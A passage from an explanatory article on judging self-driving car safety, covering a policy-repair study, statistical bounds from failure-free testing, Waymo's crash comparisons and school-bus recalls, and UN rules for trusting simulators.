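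Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which retrained the whole policy on the same unsafe scenarios:

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios that stayed safe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| With corrections | 117 of 244 | 1,451 of 1,464 | 140 |
| Fully retrained | 111 of 244 | 871 of 1,464 | 726 |

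Retraining fixed nearly as many failures as the corrections did, but it created 593 new ones. A developer who checked only the 244 known failures would have thought the two methods were about equally good. The corrections reduced the total number of unsafe scenarios by 43%. The abstract gives 48% because it leaves out the 13 new failures that the corrections caused.

Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe whenever recovery is possible. The proof assumes exact knowledge of which situations belong to each group and of how the car and traffic will move. In practice, neural networks estimate the groups, and the corrected policy still failed in 8% of the scenarios.

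### How much a clean record proves

A test with no failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a car leaves the track with probability p on each lap, its chance of completing n clean laps is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. Values of p that make this chance less than 5% are hard to believe after n clean laps. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

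p ≤ 3 / n

For ten clean laps in a simulator, the approximate bound is 30%. The approximation is rough for so few laps, and the exact formula gives 26%. Even a car that leaves the track on one lap in four would pass a ten-lap test about once in 18 attempts.

NHTSA estimates that there were about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2024. By the same formula, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

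In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used an earlier rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 2024 rate, a single death raises the requirement from 250 million to about 395 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

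The bound assumes that the car stays the same and that its test miles resemble the miles it will drive in service. A software update or a move to a snowy city can invalidate earlier test miles. At GIGAFLOW's speed, a computer can simulate 250 million miles in about 56 hours for roughly $2,000. But the bound then applies to deaths in the simulator, and more simulated miles can't correct a simulator that models pedestrians inaccurately.

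### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
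| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The reduction varies with the kind of crash. At the human rate, the taxis would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo doesn't assign fault, so the figures don't show how often another driver hit the taxi from behind.

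Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must submit to NHTSA, while the human rates come from police reports and local mileage estimates. Waymo adjusts the human rates because its taxis drive more in some parts of a city than in others. It also assumes that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes. Without that assumption, the human injury crash rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

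The 3/n bound works well for individual cities with no serious-injury crashes. Los Angeles had none in 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.045 per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.15. Atlanta also had none, but in only 8.6 million miles. The bound there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so Atlanta's record alone doesn't show that the taxis are safer than human drivers.

The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. The human drivers include people who are drunk or distracted, so the result doesn't show that the taxis are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. It points to a simulation of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, which is good evidence only if the simulation is accurate. In the simulation, Waymo's software avoided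 every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. It was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

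IIHS criticises the data behind such comparisons. Companies must report crashes but not how far their cars have driven, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The researchers also had to remove incidents that weren't real crashes and hundreds of duplicate records. The institute considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

Both comparisons measure a complete taxi service, including its sensors, maps, software and the remote staff who can respond to a car's requests for help, so they can't isolate the effect of any one training method.

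### Passing stopped school buses

In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo taxis that stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on before the lights were off or the arm was back in. According to the report, Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This is usually sensible, but it can conflict with the duty to remain stopped.

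NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 after a news report about an incident in Atlanta the month before. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. According to The Washington Times (2025), Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November, and school officials cited at least three more incidents after that.

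Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining an incident on 12 January 2026 together with the earlier ones in Austin. It has not yet determined the cause.

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with its failure at school buses, because a crash comparison doesn't count a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone. The relevant measure is violations per stopped school bus. A taxi meets very few of these buses, so its violations per mile would be low even if it passed many of them illegally.

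Two later recalls involved other unusual situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the taxis might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes taxis that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. One possible reason was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so two safety aims conflicted. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so it wouldn't reveal this problem either.

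### When regulators accept a simulation

The United States doesn't require federal approval before a company sells a new kind of car. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears, as it did with the school buses. Countries that use type approval, such as those in the European Union, check a vehicle before it goes on sale, so they must decide how much to trust simulator results.

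The United Nations has developed guidelines for this, called the New Assessment/Test Method. They combine simulation with tests on a track and on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, and monitoring after the car enters service. A manufacturer that wants its simulation results to count has to show that the simulator is credible. The guidelines look at five properties:

- Capability: what the simulator can represent, and the risks of relying on it.
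- Accuracy: how closely its results match physical measurements.
- Correctness: whether the data and program code are sound.
- Usability: whether the people who run it have the necessary training and experience.
- Fitness for purpose: whether it suits the roads and conditions in which the car will drive.

To check a simulator's accuracy, the manufacturer has to run the same manoeuvre in the simulator and with a real car. Suppose a car stops in 20 metres in the simulator and in 23 metres on a track. If the manufacturer needs the simulated distance to be within 5% of the real one, the simulator fails for that manoeuvre. Even if it passed, the test would not show whether the simulator is accurate for wet roads or pedestrians' reactions. The manufacturer also has to estimate how uncertainty in inputs, such as tyre grip, affects the results.

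GIGAFLOW's figure of 3 million km between incidents would not pass such an assessment as published, because the study includes no matching tests with a physical car. Close agreement between simulated and physical tests would not have guaranteed that Waymo found its school-bus problem in advance, because someone would also have had to think of simulating a case where the car might drive on while the bus is still stopped. The UN method also includes monitoring cars in service for failures that earlier tests miss.

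EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, already includes a credibility assessment for simulators. The UN has drafted wider rules for automated driving systems in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's approvals, such as Japan and EU members. The other is a global technical regulation for members of a separate treaty, including the United States and China, which would have to write it into national law. Both drafts require a manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

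The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted the drafts in January 2026 and sent them to its parent body for a vote in June. Under the treaty on mutual recognition, countries have about six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation. The regulation could therefore take effect around the start of 2027 at the earliest, so no manufacturer could obtain an approval under it in 2026.
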